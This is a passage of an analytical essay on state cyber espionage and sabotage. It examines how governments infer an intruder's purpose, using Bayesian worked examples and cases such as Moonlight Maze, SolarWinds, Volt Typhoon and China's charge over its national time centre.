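Chinese defenders have relied on leaks to attribute intrusions. *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation* (Schneier, 2022) recounts how Pangu Lab, a Chinese security firm, noticed an intrusion in 2013 and later attributed it to the NSA by comparing the code with tools published by a group called the Shadow Brokers. A Chinese investigation of an alleged NSA attack on Northwestern Polytechnical University used the same method. Pekingnology's *How Beijing determines US hacked Chinese university, INFRASTRUCTURE, & ~80 countries* reports that 23 of the tools were up to 97 per cent similar to leaked ones. This method did not require entering American networks, but it depended on someone else stealing and publishing the NSA's tools.

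How much these substitutes reduce the incentive to intrude depends on what a government expects to gain and to risk. Let *L* be the harm it expects from the rival's operations, *b* the share it can prevent without intruding, and *a* the share it can prevent if it also intrudes. Let *d* be the probability that the rival discovers the intrusion, and *R* the cost of the rival's reaction. Intruding is worthwhile when

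(*a* − *b*)*L* > *dR*.

Suppose *L* is 100, *a* is 0.7, *d* is 0.2 and *R* is 50, so that the expected harm from intruding is 10. A state with a poor view of internet traffic, which can prevent only 30 per cent of the harm without intruding, gains 40 by intruding and does so. A state that can prevent 65 per cent without intruding would gain only 5 and should hold back. But if its leaders assume that the rival will recognise their harmless purpose, they may estimate *R* at only 20. Their estimate of the expected harm then falls to 4, and they intrude. Better passive collection will not restrain a government that badly underestimates how its rival will react.

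### Motives other than defence

An intrusion made for another reason may still help a state defend its networks. Slayton's objection, that states also intrude for wider security and for gain, fits the NSA's spying on the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. According to The Washington Times (2021), the agency wanted to learn about Huawei's links to the Chinese military and the Communist Party, and a leaked document also noted that many of its targets communicated over Huawei's products. BYZANTINE CANDOR is easier to describe as defensive, because defenders asked for it. Yet once TAO was inside a Chinese intelligence unit's computers, it had no obvious reason to ignore whatever else it found.

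Buchanan's published reply does not address this objection, though part of it barely weakens his argument. A state that enters a rival's military networks to find out whether an invasion is coming may want only safety, yet it still makes the rival less secure. This is the security dilemma that Herz and Jervis described, with hacking as the means. However, the wider motive does make the problem harder to solve. The stronger basic network defences that Buchanan recommends would give states less reason to hack each other's hackers, but a government with excellent defences would still want to know about its rival's missiles.

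Intrusion for economic gain is a stronger objection to the argument. When hackers steal engine designs to save a company years of research, the victim's loss is the purpose of the operation, so there is no misunderstanding to clear up. To the extent that states hack each other for such reasons, their hostility reflects a real conflict of interest, which reassurance would not end. Such theft also makes defensive intrusions harder to recognise, because a government that has repeatedly lost secrets to a rival's hackers has good reason to expect another theft when it finds them in its networks again.

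### Evidence from other states

Most of the public evidence of defensive intrusion concerns the United States and its allies, largely because Snowden leaked their files. Schneier (2015), in *The Secrecy of the Snowden Documents*, thought it reasonable to assume that other countries had hacking capabilities like the NSA's. Even if he was right, that does not show that they used them for defence.

Among the Chinese operations that researchers have described more recently, Salt Typhoon comes closest to a defensive intrusion. The group broke into telecommunications companies and, according to Silent Push's *Salt Typhoon and UNC4841*, reached systems used for court-authorised wiretapping. China might learn from those systems which of its agents the Americans were watching, and DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* lists support for counterintelligence among the purposes consistent with the group's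 choice of targets. But it also lists foreign intelligence collection and preparation for war, so the case is far from purely defensive, and even the counterintelligence would protect China's spies rather than its networks.

The lack of clear cases is weak evidence that other states do not intrude for defence. Victims can usually tell what an intruder took more easily than why, and an American agency that found Chinese hackers on its own operators' computers would have strong reasons to keep it secret. For China and Russia, Buchanan's second claim therefore rests mainly on their incentives, with little direct evidence of what they have done.

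## How a target judges what an intrusion is for

When a government finds a foreign intruder in one of its networks, it usually knows little at first except that somebody got in. Buchanan's third claim is that the government will feel threatened whatever the intruder wanted. Whether that is true depends on how much the government can then work out. Here, a spy is an intruder who wants only information, even if he wants it to protect his own side's networks, and a saboteur is an intruder who is preparing an attack.

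The target cannot observe an intruder's aim, so it has to infer it from what the intruder did. Evidence helps distinguish a spy from a saboteur only if one is more likely than the other to leave it behind. Stolen passwords, for example, should not change investigators' estimate of which the intruder was, because spies and saboteurs both steal passwords.

Brown concludes that only the harm at the end distinguishes an attack from espionage, because both begin in the same way. If that were always true, the target would learn the intruder's purpose too late to do anything about it. But in some of Brown's own examples, the choice of system or the design of the malware suggests a purpose.

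### What each kind of evidence is worth

The best clue is usually the system the intruder entered. Brown argues that utilities' control systems hold little except information about the utilities themselves, which is probably useful only to someone planning an attack. Klimburg, in *Shades of Cyber Grey*, makes the same point about power grids, and thinks a target is especially likely to mistake such an intrusion for war preparation when tensions are already high. A less warlike explanation is that the intruder is using a badly secured control system to reach other networks. Brown mentions thieves who used credentials stolen from the retailer Target's air-conditioning contractor to reach the personal data of 70 million customers. A spy could do something similar but would normally have easier routes, so a lasting presence on a power station's controls should make the target think sabotage is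 considerably more likely.

This clue is much weaker for the intrusions at the centre of Buchanan's argument. A state might break into the computers of a rival's hackers to learn what they are planning, as the NSA did in BYZANTINE CANDOR, or so that it can disable them on the first day of a war. Military command networks are just as ambiguous, since they hold valuable secrets and are also worth shutting down.

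The files an intruder copies are also evidence of his purpose. A saboteur needs wiring diagrams, equipment settings and a map of the network, while a spy usually wants documents and messages. But a spy also needs a map to find his way around the network, and a saboteur has no reason to leave valuable documents he comes across. Engineering files copied from a power station are therefore fairly strong evidence of planned sabotage, while stolen emails are only weak evidence of spying. The target may not even know what the intruder took, because it is hard to establish whether a patient and careful intruder stole or altered anything, as Brown says.

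Klimburg's three grades of intelligence collection can help a target judge an intruder's tools. "Intercept" means reading traffic from a cable, "access" means reading directly from something like an email account or a database, and "presence" means being on the target's network or device, for example by running code there. A state with intercept or access can usually only read. With presence, it can also interrupt, falsify or destroy, so an implant is more worrying than a tap. But a tap does not prove that the intruder only intends to read, because a device attached to an undersea cable could, as Brown notes, include the means to jam it.

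If investigators find an implant with a payload made to trip circuit breakers, they can be nearly certain that its purpose is not spying. Finding no such payload is much less informative. Brown saw little chance of anyone mistaking the purpose of the malware that spread through American military networks in 2008, because there were no reports that it could damage them. That seems too confident, because an intruder can send new code later. Klimburg adds that advanced intruders often leave encrypted code that defenders may be unable to read. Ordinary spying tools can also do damage. According to Brown, the hackers who attacked Sony deleted data with the same capabilities they had used to copy it.

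The length of an intruder's stay is almost worthless as evidence of his purpose. A saboteur stays to keep the option of attacking, and a spy stays because new information keeps arriving and because he has to spread large downloads over days or weeks to avoid setting off alarms. What the intruder did during his stay is more useful evidence. If he spent two years inside a water company's network and copied nothing, spying is an unlikely explanation, unless he was keeping his access as a route into another network.

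Knowing which organisation was behind an intrusion helps a little in judging its purpose. A civilian intelligence service is more likely to be spying than a military unit that trains for attacks, but the service can pass its access on to the armed forces. In the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, Nina Kollars points out that skilled hackers move in and out of government work, so a victim often cannot tell whether a state ordered an intrusion, encouraged it or merely benefited from it. Nye mentions Chinese hackers who worked for the military during office hours and for themselves afterwards.

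A target may judge an intrusion more by events outside the network than by anything inside it. Lewis (2018) argues that factors outside cyberspace, such as political trends in relations between states, determine how people perceive cybersecurity. A rival's implant in a railway's signalling system looks much more threatening if the rival is also moving troops towards the border. *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents* proposes to make such judgements more systematic by adapting the methods American intelligence agencies already use to warn of other threats.

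However, spies are also busier in a crisis. A government that fears an attack wants to know what its rival will do, and may order its hackers into every network they can reach. A sudden rise in intrusions is therefore likely whether the intruder is planning a war or fears one.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It is easiest to apply to odds:

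odds of sabotage after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence from a saboteur ÷ probability of the evidence from a spy)

Suppose, for illustration, that the target initially puts the chance that an intruder is planning an attack at 5 per cent. The attack would cause the target a loss of 100. Acting now would avert the attack but cause a loss of 10. The target would try to remove the intruder anyway, so acting here means something more drastic, such as taking part of the power grid offline and rebuilding it, or disabling the servers the rival's hackers work from. Acting is worthwhile if the chance of attack multiplied by 100 is more than 10, so the target acts when it puts that chance above 10 per cent.

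A 5 per cent chance that the intruder is a saboteur is odds of 1 to 19. Evidence that is equally likely to come from a spy or a saboteur multiplies the odds by 1, so the estimate stays at 5 per cent and the target does not act. If the evidence is ten times more likely to come from a saboteur, as might be true of an implant on a substation's controls, the odds become 10 to 19, or about 34 per cent, and the target acts. In a crisis, the target might start from 20 per cent, which is above the threshold for acting before it has looked at any evidence.

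| Evidence | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times likelier from a spy | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Equally likely from either | 5% | 20% |
| Ten times likelier from a saboteur | 34% | 71% |

If 50 of 1,000 intrusions are by saboteurs and 950 are by spies, and a clue turns up in 40 per cent of the saboteurs' intrusions and 4 per cent of the spies', the target will find the clue 58 times, in 20 cases of sabotage and 38 of spying. An intruder who leaves the clue is therefore still probably a spy, with a 34 per cent chance of being a saboteur. If each response does 10 units of harm and each act of sabotage would do 100, responding every time does 580 units of harm and prevents 2,000. On these figures the target is right to act, even though it will be wrong about the intruder in about two cases out of three. Some of the 38 spies may have broken in only to protect their own networks,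 and their governments would see the response as unprovoked. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that the longer governments take to reduce the risks from this kind of ambiguity, the more likely an unnecessary military conflict becomes.

In the calm case, the target needs a little evidence of sabotage before it acts. Evidence that a saboteur is slightly more than twice as likely as a spy to leave will raise its estimate of sabotage from 5 per cent to above 10. In the crisis case, the target acts unless it finds evidence that a spy is at least 2.25 times as likely as a saboteur to leave, which is enough to lower the estimate from 20 per cent to 10.

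Evidence that an intruder is only spying is hard to find, because in the early stages a saboteur does most of what a spy does. Suppose one saboteur in ten has already installed a destructive payload by the time the target discovers him, and spies never install one. A payload would then show that the intruder is a saboteur. But if the target initially put the chance that he is a saboteur at 20 per cent, finding no payload would lower it only to about 18 per cent.

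Analysts can also go wrong by counting the same clue twice. Suppose an intruder reached a substation's controls and copied its wiring diagrams, and an analyst judges each fact to be ten times more likely if the intruder is a saboteur than if not. Treating the two facts as independent raises the estimated chance of sabotage from 5 per cent to 84 per cent. But anyone who gets into a substation's controls will find mostly engineering files there, so the diagrams add little evidence, and the estimate should stay much closer to the 34 per cent implied by the access alone.

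The 10 per cent threshold assumes that acting would avert all the expected harm and provoke no retaliation. If acting would avert only half of the harm, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. If it would avert all the harm but provoke retaliation that adds 15 to the target's losses, the threshold rises to 25 per cent, and the starting estimate in the crisis case is no longer enough by itself to justify acting. A government that ignores the rival's likely reaction will therefore act too readily.

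### What the intruder wants now and what the access permits later

The intruder's aims may also change while he still has access. Suppose an informant in the rival's government proves beyond doubt that the intruder is currently only a spy, but there is a 12 per cent chance that the government will decide to use his access for an attack before the target can expel him. That chance is above the target's threshold, so the target still has reason to act despite the proof. Without the informant, the target would add the 5 per cent chance that the intruder is already a saboteur to 12 per cent of the remaining 95 per cent, for a total of about 16 per cent.

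A target that discovers an intruder will try to expel him at once, but it may not find every foothold. *Intelligence in Cyber* (2017) compares finding an implant to catching a human spy, which brings "mingled satisfaction and fear", and observes that finding none may not inspire confidence either. The longer the search takes, the more time the rival has to turn from spying to sabotage. If the chance of that is 1 per cent each month, the cumulative chance passes 10 per cent in the eleventh month.

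A rival's aims can change if, for example, it gets a new leader or a dispute turns into a crisis. Brown suggests that the access itself could give a future attacker the idea of using it. Some intruders may not have a settled aim for the target to discover. The trade publication OODA Loop describes "strategic penetration for future exploitation", in which a state pursues prosperity but keeps footholds in critical infrastructure in case of conflict. The leaders of such a state may not have decided whether they will use those footholds.

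The target has to judge what the intruder wants now separately from what his access would let him do later. His behaviour is evidence mainly of his present aims. What he could do later is largely an engineering problem, which the target is well placed to study because it owns the network. Its engineers can work out which machines he could reach from his foothold, how much damage he could do there, and how much more he would have to learn before he could do it.

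The 12 per cent in the example is too high for some kinds of access and too low for others. An intruder confined to a server full of old personnel files might be able to cause harm of only 5, so spending 10 to prevent it would never be worthwhile, however hostile he was. An intruder with administrator privileges across a hospital network could wipe its computers with little further preparation. Someone who has been reading emails at an electricity company might need months of reconnaissance before he could damage a turbine, which would give the defenders time to catch him.

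### The reply that everyone spies

Governments may take intrusions more calmly than this arithmetic suggests, because they know everyone spies. Martin Libicki, who wrote *Drawing Inferences from Cyber Espionage* (2018), told The CyberWire that cyber espionage is a legitimate state activity, with a few caveats, and that cyber attack is not. *Shape or Deter Cyber Espionage*, by a British government analyst, treats cyber espionage as the natural evolution of intelligence gathering. Brown observes that when states catch each other's spies, they rarely do more than punish the spy and expel some diplomats. He suggests that states may have come to tolerate this kind of spying because it makes them all somewhat safer, by reducing surprise and showing them each other's intentions.

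Some officials accept espionage even when they are the victims. Limn's *The Spy Who Pwned Me* quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, on China's theft of American government personnel records. He acknowledged that he would have taken the equivalent Chinese records given the chance.

The reply is that the example's starting estimate of 5 per cent is too high. If only one intruder in a hundred is planning an attack, evidence that a saboteur is ten times as likely to leave as other intruders are raises the estimate to just over 9 per cent, and the target does not act. A government that thinks this way could tolerate even an implant on a substation's controls. The more routine spying there is, the smaller the share of intruders who are saboteurs, so heavy espionage in peacetime may make each new discovery less alarming.

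This argument is good for the average intrusion, but that average includes a huge number of break-ins to email accounts and office networks. The target needs to estimate how often intrusions like the one it has found, by this rival at this moment, are preparation for attack. Its starting estimate could reasonably be far below 1 per cent for a foreign ministry's email server and 20 per cent for an air-defence network during a border crisis.

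The reply also assumes that spies seldom turn into saboteurs. If the target puts the chance of a planned attack at 1 per cent, but sees a 12 per cent chance that a government now only spying will later decide to attack, the total is about 13 per cent, and it acts. To remain calm, it has to believe that the rival will keep preferring information to disruption. Lindsay points out that an attack can end the spying that relied on the same methods, which gives some support to that belief, at least until a war seems close.

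According to Limn, American intelligence and defence circles hold that the scale of a hack does not turn espionage into warfare, and that "intent is key". Officials can apply that rule to their own side's operations because they know what those are for. They have to guess the purpose of intrusions they suffer, and may fail to apply the rule to them. Schneier (2014), in *Computer Network Exploitation vs. Computer Network Attack*, recalls that Americans called Chinese spying "cyberattacks" and sometimes spoke of war, then used much milder words when Snowden revealed that the NSA had been doing the same thing. In his reply to the roundtable, Buchanan notes that a deputy defence secretary told Congress the country was "in the middle of a cyber war" over a Russian espionage campaign.

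Tolerating intrusions is also risky, because a saboteur can enter early, behave like a spy, and expect little reaction until he is ready to attack. A government that understands this may stop tolerating intrusions when relations deteriorate, but it will then have little evidence for judging what an intrusion is for. Most of what it has learned about foreign intruders comes from peacetime, when almost all of them had good reason not to attack.

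## Cases in which governments had to tell spying from preparation

In his introduction to his roundtable with colleagues, Joseph Nye wrote that it is often difficult to separate scouting an opponent's capabilities from preparing the battlefield. There are exceptions, and governments have explained their reading of enough intrusions to show some of them. Two of the earliest cases alarmed John Hamre, the American deputy defence secretary in the late 1990s.

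### Solar Sunrise and Moonlight Maze

In February 1998, while the United States was moving forces to the Gulf for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders got into unclassified Defense Department computers at several military bases. The investigation became known as Solar Sunrise. The intruders exploited a known flaw in the Solaris operating system, planted programs that recorded passwords, and came back later to collect them. Some of their traffic passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. The military relied on unclassified systems like these for logistics, and officials feared that Iraq was trying to delay the deployment. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen.

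By the end of the month, the FBI had traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California, whose mentor was an 18-year-old Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum.

The case against Iraq had rested on the timing and route of the intrusions, and neither deserved much weight. Hackers of every kind route their traffic through machines abroad, and teenagers break into military computers whether or not there is a crisis. Investigators had found stolen passwords inside the networks, but these didn't reveal the intruders' purpose. The crisis had made an Iraqi attack seem so likely that uninformative evidence looked like confirmation. Solar Sunrise only partly supports Buchanan's argument, because officials had misidentified the intruders. No state was behind the intrusions, so the question of what a state wanted never properly arose.

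In 1998, American investigators discovered Moonlight Maze, a state operation in which hackers had spent about two years copying files from the Defense Department, NASA, the Energy Department, universities and research laboratories. The files were unclassified but included designs for military hardware. Investigators traced the activity to Russia, which denied involvement. There was good evidence that the purpose was spying, because the intruders had taken an enormous number of documents and nobody reported any damage.

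Later evidence has supported that reading. In 2017, researchers from the security firm Kaspersky and King's College London studied logs that an administrator had kept from one of the relay servers. They found similarities between the old code and a tool later used by Turla, a Russian-speaking group known for espionage.

When Hamre told Congress that the country was in the middle of a cyber war, he was talking about Moonlight Maze. A government can know that an intruder is only copying files and still regard copying on that scale as a hostile act, so his words don't show that he mistook spying for sabotage. Buchanan's third claim, that the target feels threatened, can be true even when the target has classified the intrusion correctly.

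### SolarWinds

In December 2020, the security firm FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden a back door in updates to Orion, a network-management program from the Texas company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates. American officials later said the hackers had exploited this access at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

Within days, some politicians compared the operation to war. Senator Dick Durbin called it virtually a declaration of war by Russia, and Senator Chris Coons said it was hard to distinguish from an act of aggression that qualifies as war. At that point, the victims were still working out which of their systems the hackers had entered.

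In April 2021, the White House formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, for the operation and called it espionage. But the same statement said the compromise had given the SVR the ability to spy on or potentially disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems, and it described this as a concern for public safety as well as national security.

The evidence for espionage was fairly strong. Lonergan (2021), in *Cyberspace Is Neither Just an Intelligence Contest*, points to the compromise of senior officials' emails, which has a clear intelligence purpose. The hackers were also selective. They had a back door into some 18,000 organisations but followed it up in fewer than one in a hundred, with government departments prominent among them. Someone planning mass disruption would have had more reason to follow it up in many more. However, Lonergan adds that Russia could have used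 the access for coercion, particularly at telecommunications and financial companies.

No disruptive attack through the SolarWinds back door has come to light. This fits the official reading that the intrusion was espionage but can't prove it, because the SVR lost much of its access when the intrusion was discovered, before it had any occasion to switch from spying to disruption.

Lonergan thought a Chinese operation against Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, probably created greater risks. To gather as much information as possible, the hackers planted web shells, small programs that let an outsider send commands to a server, in tens of thousands of networks. Criminals who had nothing to do with the operation could then exploit the same openings to steal data or install ransomware, so a victim who correctly identified it as spying would still have been in danger.

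### How American agencies read Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is the most important case because American agencies ruled out ordinary spying and gave reasons, though they did not reach that conclusion at first. As Fortune (2024) recounts, Microsoft disclosed in May 2023 that the group had been gaining and keeping access to infrastructure providers' networks since mid-2021. Microsoft thought the group probably wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In December 2023, Lumen emphasized spying, describing the group's network of hijacked routers as essential to its "strategic intelligence collection operations".

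In February 2024, the FBI, the NSA, CISA, which is responsible for protecting civilian infrastructure, and other American agencies published an advisory on the intrusions (CISA, 2024). The hackers had entered the office networks of organisations mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. Some of these were in Guam, which has large American military bases. The agencies found the choice of targets and the pattern of behaviour "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage", and concluded with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning itself to disrupt control systems. At one water utility, the hackers had spent nine months moving through the network towards machines that could reach such systems.

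Agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain joined the advisory. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* attributes the finding to "the U.S. authoring agencies". The allies endorsed this American judgement, but that wording doesn't indicate that they reached it separately, so their support adds less than it might appear to.

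American officials argued more bluntly in public that the choice of targets pointed to preparation for attack. General Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA and Cyber Command, said there was "no reason for them to be in our water", according to PBS. FBI director Christopher Wray told Congress that the hackers were preparing to "wreak havoc" if China decided to strike, and that they were not focused only on political and military targets, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, said the hackers were trying to lie dormant in infrastructure networks with "no intelligence value", as quoted by The Washington Times (2024).

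Haugh's claim is too strong for some of the targets. Telephone companies are among the most valuable targets for a spy, and a port's records would show which military cargo was moving. Even a water or power company might reveal something, since a surge in demand at a base could be an early sign of mobilisation. McLaughlin, summarising officials' views in 2026, described the group's targets as great for intelligence gathering as well as useful for causing physical damage. Haugh's argument is strongest for small utilities far from any base, where a spy seems unlikely to learn anything that could justify years of effort.

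The agencies may also have had evidence that they did not publish. In *Joyce Written Statement* (2024), Rob Joyce, who was a senior NSA official at the time of the first advisory, explains that the government discovered and validated the activity by combining foreign intelligence with information from industry. He does not say what the intelligence was. If it included Chinese officials or hackers discussing their aims, the agencies had a much better basis for their conclusion than the list of victims, and the United States would also have learned the purpose of an intrusion partly by spying on the intruder.

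### What the intruders did inside the utilities

In early 2024, much of the public case that Volt Typhoon was preparing for attack still depended on which sites the hackers had entered. Robert Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, was tracking an overlapping group he called Voltzite. He said in ASIS International's *Rising Global Tensions Make Industrial Environments Ripe Target* that his team worried about the strategic sites the group had chosen, rather than about any tools it had deployed for attacking infrastructure.

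Two years later, Dragos (2026) described what the group did once inside. Voltzite had broken into cellular gateways, devices that connect remote equipment over the mobile network, to reach the operations of American pipelines. It then moved to engineering workstations, the computers engineers use to program industrial equipment. It manipulated their software to extract configuration files and alarm data, and investigated which operating conditions would shut down a process.

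Dragos responded by reclassifying the group as being in the second stage of a standard model of industrial attacks. In the first stage, the attacker breaks in and gathers information, as a spy would. In the second, the attacker develops and tests an attack on a particular industrial process.

This is much better evidence of preparation than the choice of target alone. A thief of industrial secrets might copy the configuration files, but the conditions that trigger a shutdown are mainly useful to someone who wants to cause one. A careful spy might also want to know them to avoid tripping an alarm by accident, but nobody has suggested a good reason, other than sabotage, for being on a pipeline's engineering workstation. Dragos sells protection to utilities, so it benefits when they are worried. It also claims only that Voltzite shares "technical overlaps" with Volt Typhoon, not that they are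 the same people.

Dragos also reported that a different group, Kamacite, had mapped control loops across American infrastructure. A control loop consists of a sensor, a controller that reads it, and the machinery that the controller adjusts. Between March and July 2025, Kamacite scanned American operators' display screens, motor drives, meters and gateways. Scanning a device is reconnaissance and does not require entering the utility's network.

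The strongest reason to worry about Kamacite is that, according to Dragos, its work enables the operations of Electrum, a group that overlaps with Sandworm, the Russian military hackers behind NotPetya. In December 2025, Electrum tried to disrupt combined heat and power plants and the management systems for renewable energy in Poland. Reconnaissance by a group whose partners regularly attack power systems is more likely to be preparation for an attack than the same scans by a group that has only stolen documents.

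### China's denials and the Geneva meeting

China called the American allegations baseless, according to PBS. A Foreign Ministry spokesman had earlier described China as the biggest victim of cyber attacks. In 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published reports claiming that Volt Typhoon was a ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented the link to the Chinese state.

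In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December had linked the intrusions into American infrastructure to Washington's support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but the American officials present took them as a tacit acknowledgement and a warning.

If the report is right, it supports the American reading, because the theft of information would make little sense as a warning over Taiwan. But the account came from the American side, and the Chinese officials may have meant less than their listeners thought. China could also gain from letting the United States believe that access obtained for spying was ready for sabotage, so a remark meant to deter is weak evidence of why the hackers originally broke in.

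### The targets of Silent Train

Lumen's October 2026 findings on Silent Train, the shifting chain of relays it traced through patterns of traffic, make it harder to tell spying from preparation. According to The Vanguard USA, most of the targets were American government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, where a spy would expect to find secrets. But the victims also included satellite operators, emergency services and companies in water, energy and transport, and two anonymous sources said that hackers had targeted Energy Department facilities over the previous year.

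Lumen nevertheless judged that the pattern was consistent with pre-positioning for a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. Help Net Security gives two reasons. The hackers most often targeted Hawaii, California and Texas, which host military bases and the communications and logistics networks that support American operations in the region. The victims, though diverse, also each offered a route to wider networks, customers or essential operations.

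Both observations would also fit espionage. A Chinese spy seeking information about American plans for the Pacific would concentrate on the same states and contractors, and would also want a single break-in that opened many networks. The hackers' actions are equally ambiguous. They reserved Silent Train for their most sensitive work, including stealing passwords and removing data. Cisco's researchers found that a group using overlapping infrastructure had installed malware called KeyDrift on the controllers of corporate networks. KeyDrift extracts keying material, which protects data in transit, so it may help an intruder read other people's traffic. It also provides lasting access to the controllers, from which an intruder might be able to disrupt the network.

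Lumen described the group's activity as intelligence collection in 2023 and as pre-positioning in 2026, although the targets it described in 2026 were mostly of a kind that spies favour. Three more years of monitoring may have justified the change. The official verdict of 2024 may also have influenced how Lumen interpreted ambiguous evidence.

The people grouped under the name Volt Typhoon probably both spy and prepare for sabotage. The conclusion about sabotage is well supported for the utilities, especially if Voltzite is the same group. It is much less certain for a university or defence contractor whose network the group entered through Silent Train. Security companies give a name like Volt Typhoon to a cluster of similar activity, and the intrusions in a cluster may have different purposes.

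### QTFY

American officials exposed another Chinese operation, QTFY, in August 2026. CyberScoop called it espionage, although its targets included utilities, telecommunications companies and hospitals. The group had been active since 2018 and had entered the networks of the Justice and Energy Departments, the Federal Reserve and NASA. In September 2024, it used previously unknown flaws in Ivanti software to get into three national laboratories. It also tried and failed to get into the Senate in March 2026 and an American election system in June.

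Both Volt Typhoon and QTFY broke into utilities, but such an intrusion is stronger evidence of preparation for sabotage when the intruder has picked the utility out. Volt Typhoon typically used a Silent Train session against one to five organisations, and often only one. QTFY's scanning platform, QScan, carried more than 200 exploits, and on one day in 2024 it processed over two million scanning and exploitation tasks. A search on that scale will turn up vulnerable utilities even if nobody is looking for them. Most of the victims that officials named hold information a government would want, and CyberScoop's account does not describe QTFY studying control systems.

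There is still reason to doubt the label. QTFY worked through a front company in Nanjing and, according to officials, collaborated with other state-sponsored groups. A company that finds openings for several clients may not know what each of them wants, so one client could use its platform to copy files from a laboratory and another to prepare an attack on a power company. Officials did not clearly separate spying from attack either. The Justice Department's senior national security official said that the hackers used the tools to "mount online attacks against our nation's critical infrastructure".

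Officials may also extend a conclusion about one Chinese group to others. In autumn 2026, American and allied agencies accused the Chinese firm Integrity Technology Group of supporting intrusions into government, manufacturing, healthcare, law enforcement and education. ExecutiveGov reports that a senior CISA official responded to the case by saying that hackers affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in infrastructure to disrupt it when they choose. That may well be true of some of them, but intrusions into targets such as police agencies and schools are poor evidence for it.

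### China's charge over its national time centre

In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates and distributes Beijing Time, the country's standard time. Power grids, banks, transport and the armed forces depend on accurate clocks. The ministry warned that interference could cause blackouts, paralyse transport and make space launches fail (Cui, 2025, *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*).

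Beijing alleged preparation for sabotage. According to *China reports seizing solid evidence of US NSA cyber intrusion* (2025), by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, the NSA tried to penetrate the national time centre's high-precision ground-based timing system and implant capabilities to "paralyze or destroy it". The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* describes this system as essentially a land-based backup for China's satellite navigation. An enemy who planned to jam the satellites would want to disable the backup as well.

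The ministry said it had evidence but gave none in its announcement, as Associated Press' *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) noted. The evidence came in a technical report from CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team, which Huanqiu's *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布* carries in full. CNCERT describes a long operation:

- From March 2022, the hackers exploited a flaw in a foreign brand of phone to monitor more than ten of the centre's staff. That September, they took the login details for an office computer from a network administrator's phone.
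- Between April and August 2023, they logged on to that computer more than 80 times and used it to explore the network.
- From August 2023, they installed specialised tools, which they upgraded the following spring.
- In June and July 2024, they stole data from other machines on the internal network, including an authentication server, which checks users' identities.

CNCERT counted 42 tools, modules and malicious files, and sorted the main tools into three types: those that keep a foothold, those that build encrypted tunnels for communication, and those that steal data. It describes no tool for stopping clocks or damaging equipment. It says the upgraded tools were meant for long-term penetration and stealing secrets, and mentions an attempt to attack the timing system without explaining what the hackers did to it. The operation looks like espionage on the published evidence, and the technical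 report does not contain enough evidence to support the allegation of sabotage.

The allegation could still be true. The data-stealing tool is a framework that does nothing until its controller sends it modules, and CNCERT emphasises that the hackers could combine modules to suit the target. They could have sent a destructive one later. The centre, like a military headquarters, would interest both spies and saboteurs, and reaching an authentication server is a sensible step towards the timing system whether the aim is to learn how it works or to sabotage it.

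The evidence that the NSA was responsible is stronger, though not conclusive. CNCERT's main evidence was that the data-stealing tool closely resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform, and that one tool hid in the same place in Windows as earlier NSA malware. It also published addresses of the control servers. But DanderSpritz leaked in 2017, so other hackers have been able to study it since then. The Record points out that neither China's allies nor private security companies have supported the charge. The NSA neither confirmed nor denied it.

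### What the choice of target can reveal

These cases are hard to reconcile with Brown's conclusion that only the resulting harm distinguishes an attack from espionage. American agencies had good reason to suspect preparation for sabotage when they found Chinese hackers in small water companies, and what Dragos later saw on engineering workstations strengthened that suspicion. Nye's more modest claim still holds, because the purpose of the intrusions remained unclear at the time centre and at many of the organisations that Volt Typhoon entered through Silent Train.

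None of these cases tests the clue where it is weakest, because no government announced that it had found a rival inside its own hackers' computers, where Buchanan's defensive intrusions would take place.

Attackers who know that defenders use this clue, and treat any intruder in a water company as a saboteur, can instead break into the firm that manages the company's network and wait there among the data of hundreds of other customers. Silent Train's victims included such firms. A correct judgment of a group's intent may also become outdated. Dragos describes an Iranian-linked group, Bauxite, that moved from gaining access and causing disruption to wiping Israeli computers during the war of June 2025.

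Most judgments about whether these intrusions were spying or preparation come from the targets themselves or from companies that sell them security. An accusation of preparation is weaker evidence if the accuser often makes it in cases of mere spying. Suppose an agency alleges preparation for sabotage in 90 per cent of the cases where it is true, and an outsider initially puts the chance of preparation at 20 per cent. If the agency also alleges preparation in 60 per cent of spying cases, its accusation should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 27 per cent. If it makes that mistake in just 10 per cent of spying cases, the estimate should rise to about 69 per cent.

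American agencies have some credibility in distinguishing spying from preparation for sabotage, because they called both SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon's intrusions into telephone companies espionage when a more alarming label was available. Chinese authorities have a similar record on a smaller scale. According to The Record, they accused the NSA in 2022 of stealing sensitive information from Northwestern Polytechnical University, and in 2023 they complained about the intelligence value of data from hacked earthquake monitors. So when either government alleges preparation for sabotage, the charge deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot check it against the victims' logs, and both governments have reasons to make the other look dangerous.

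## Whether fear of intrusion leads to escalation

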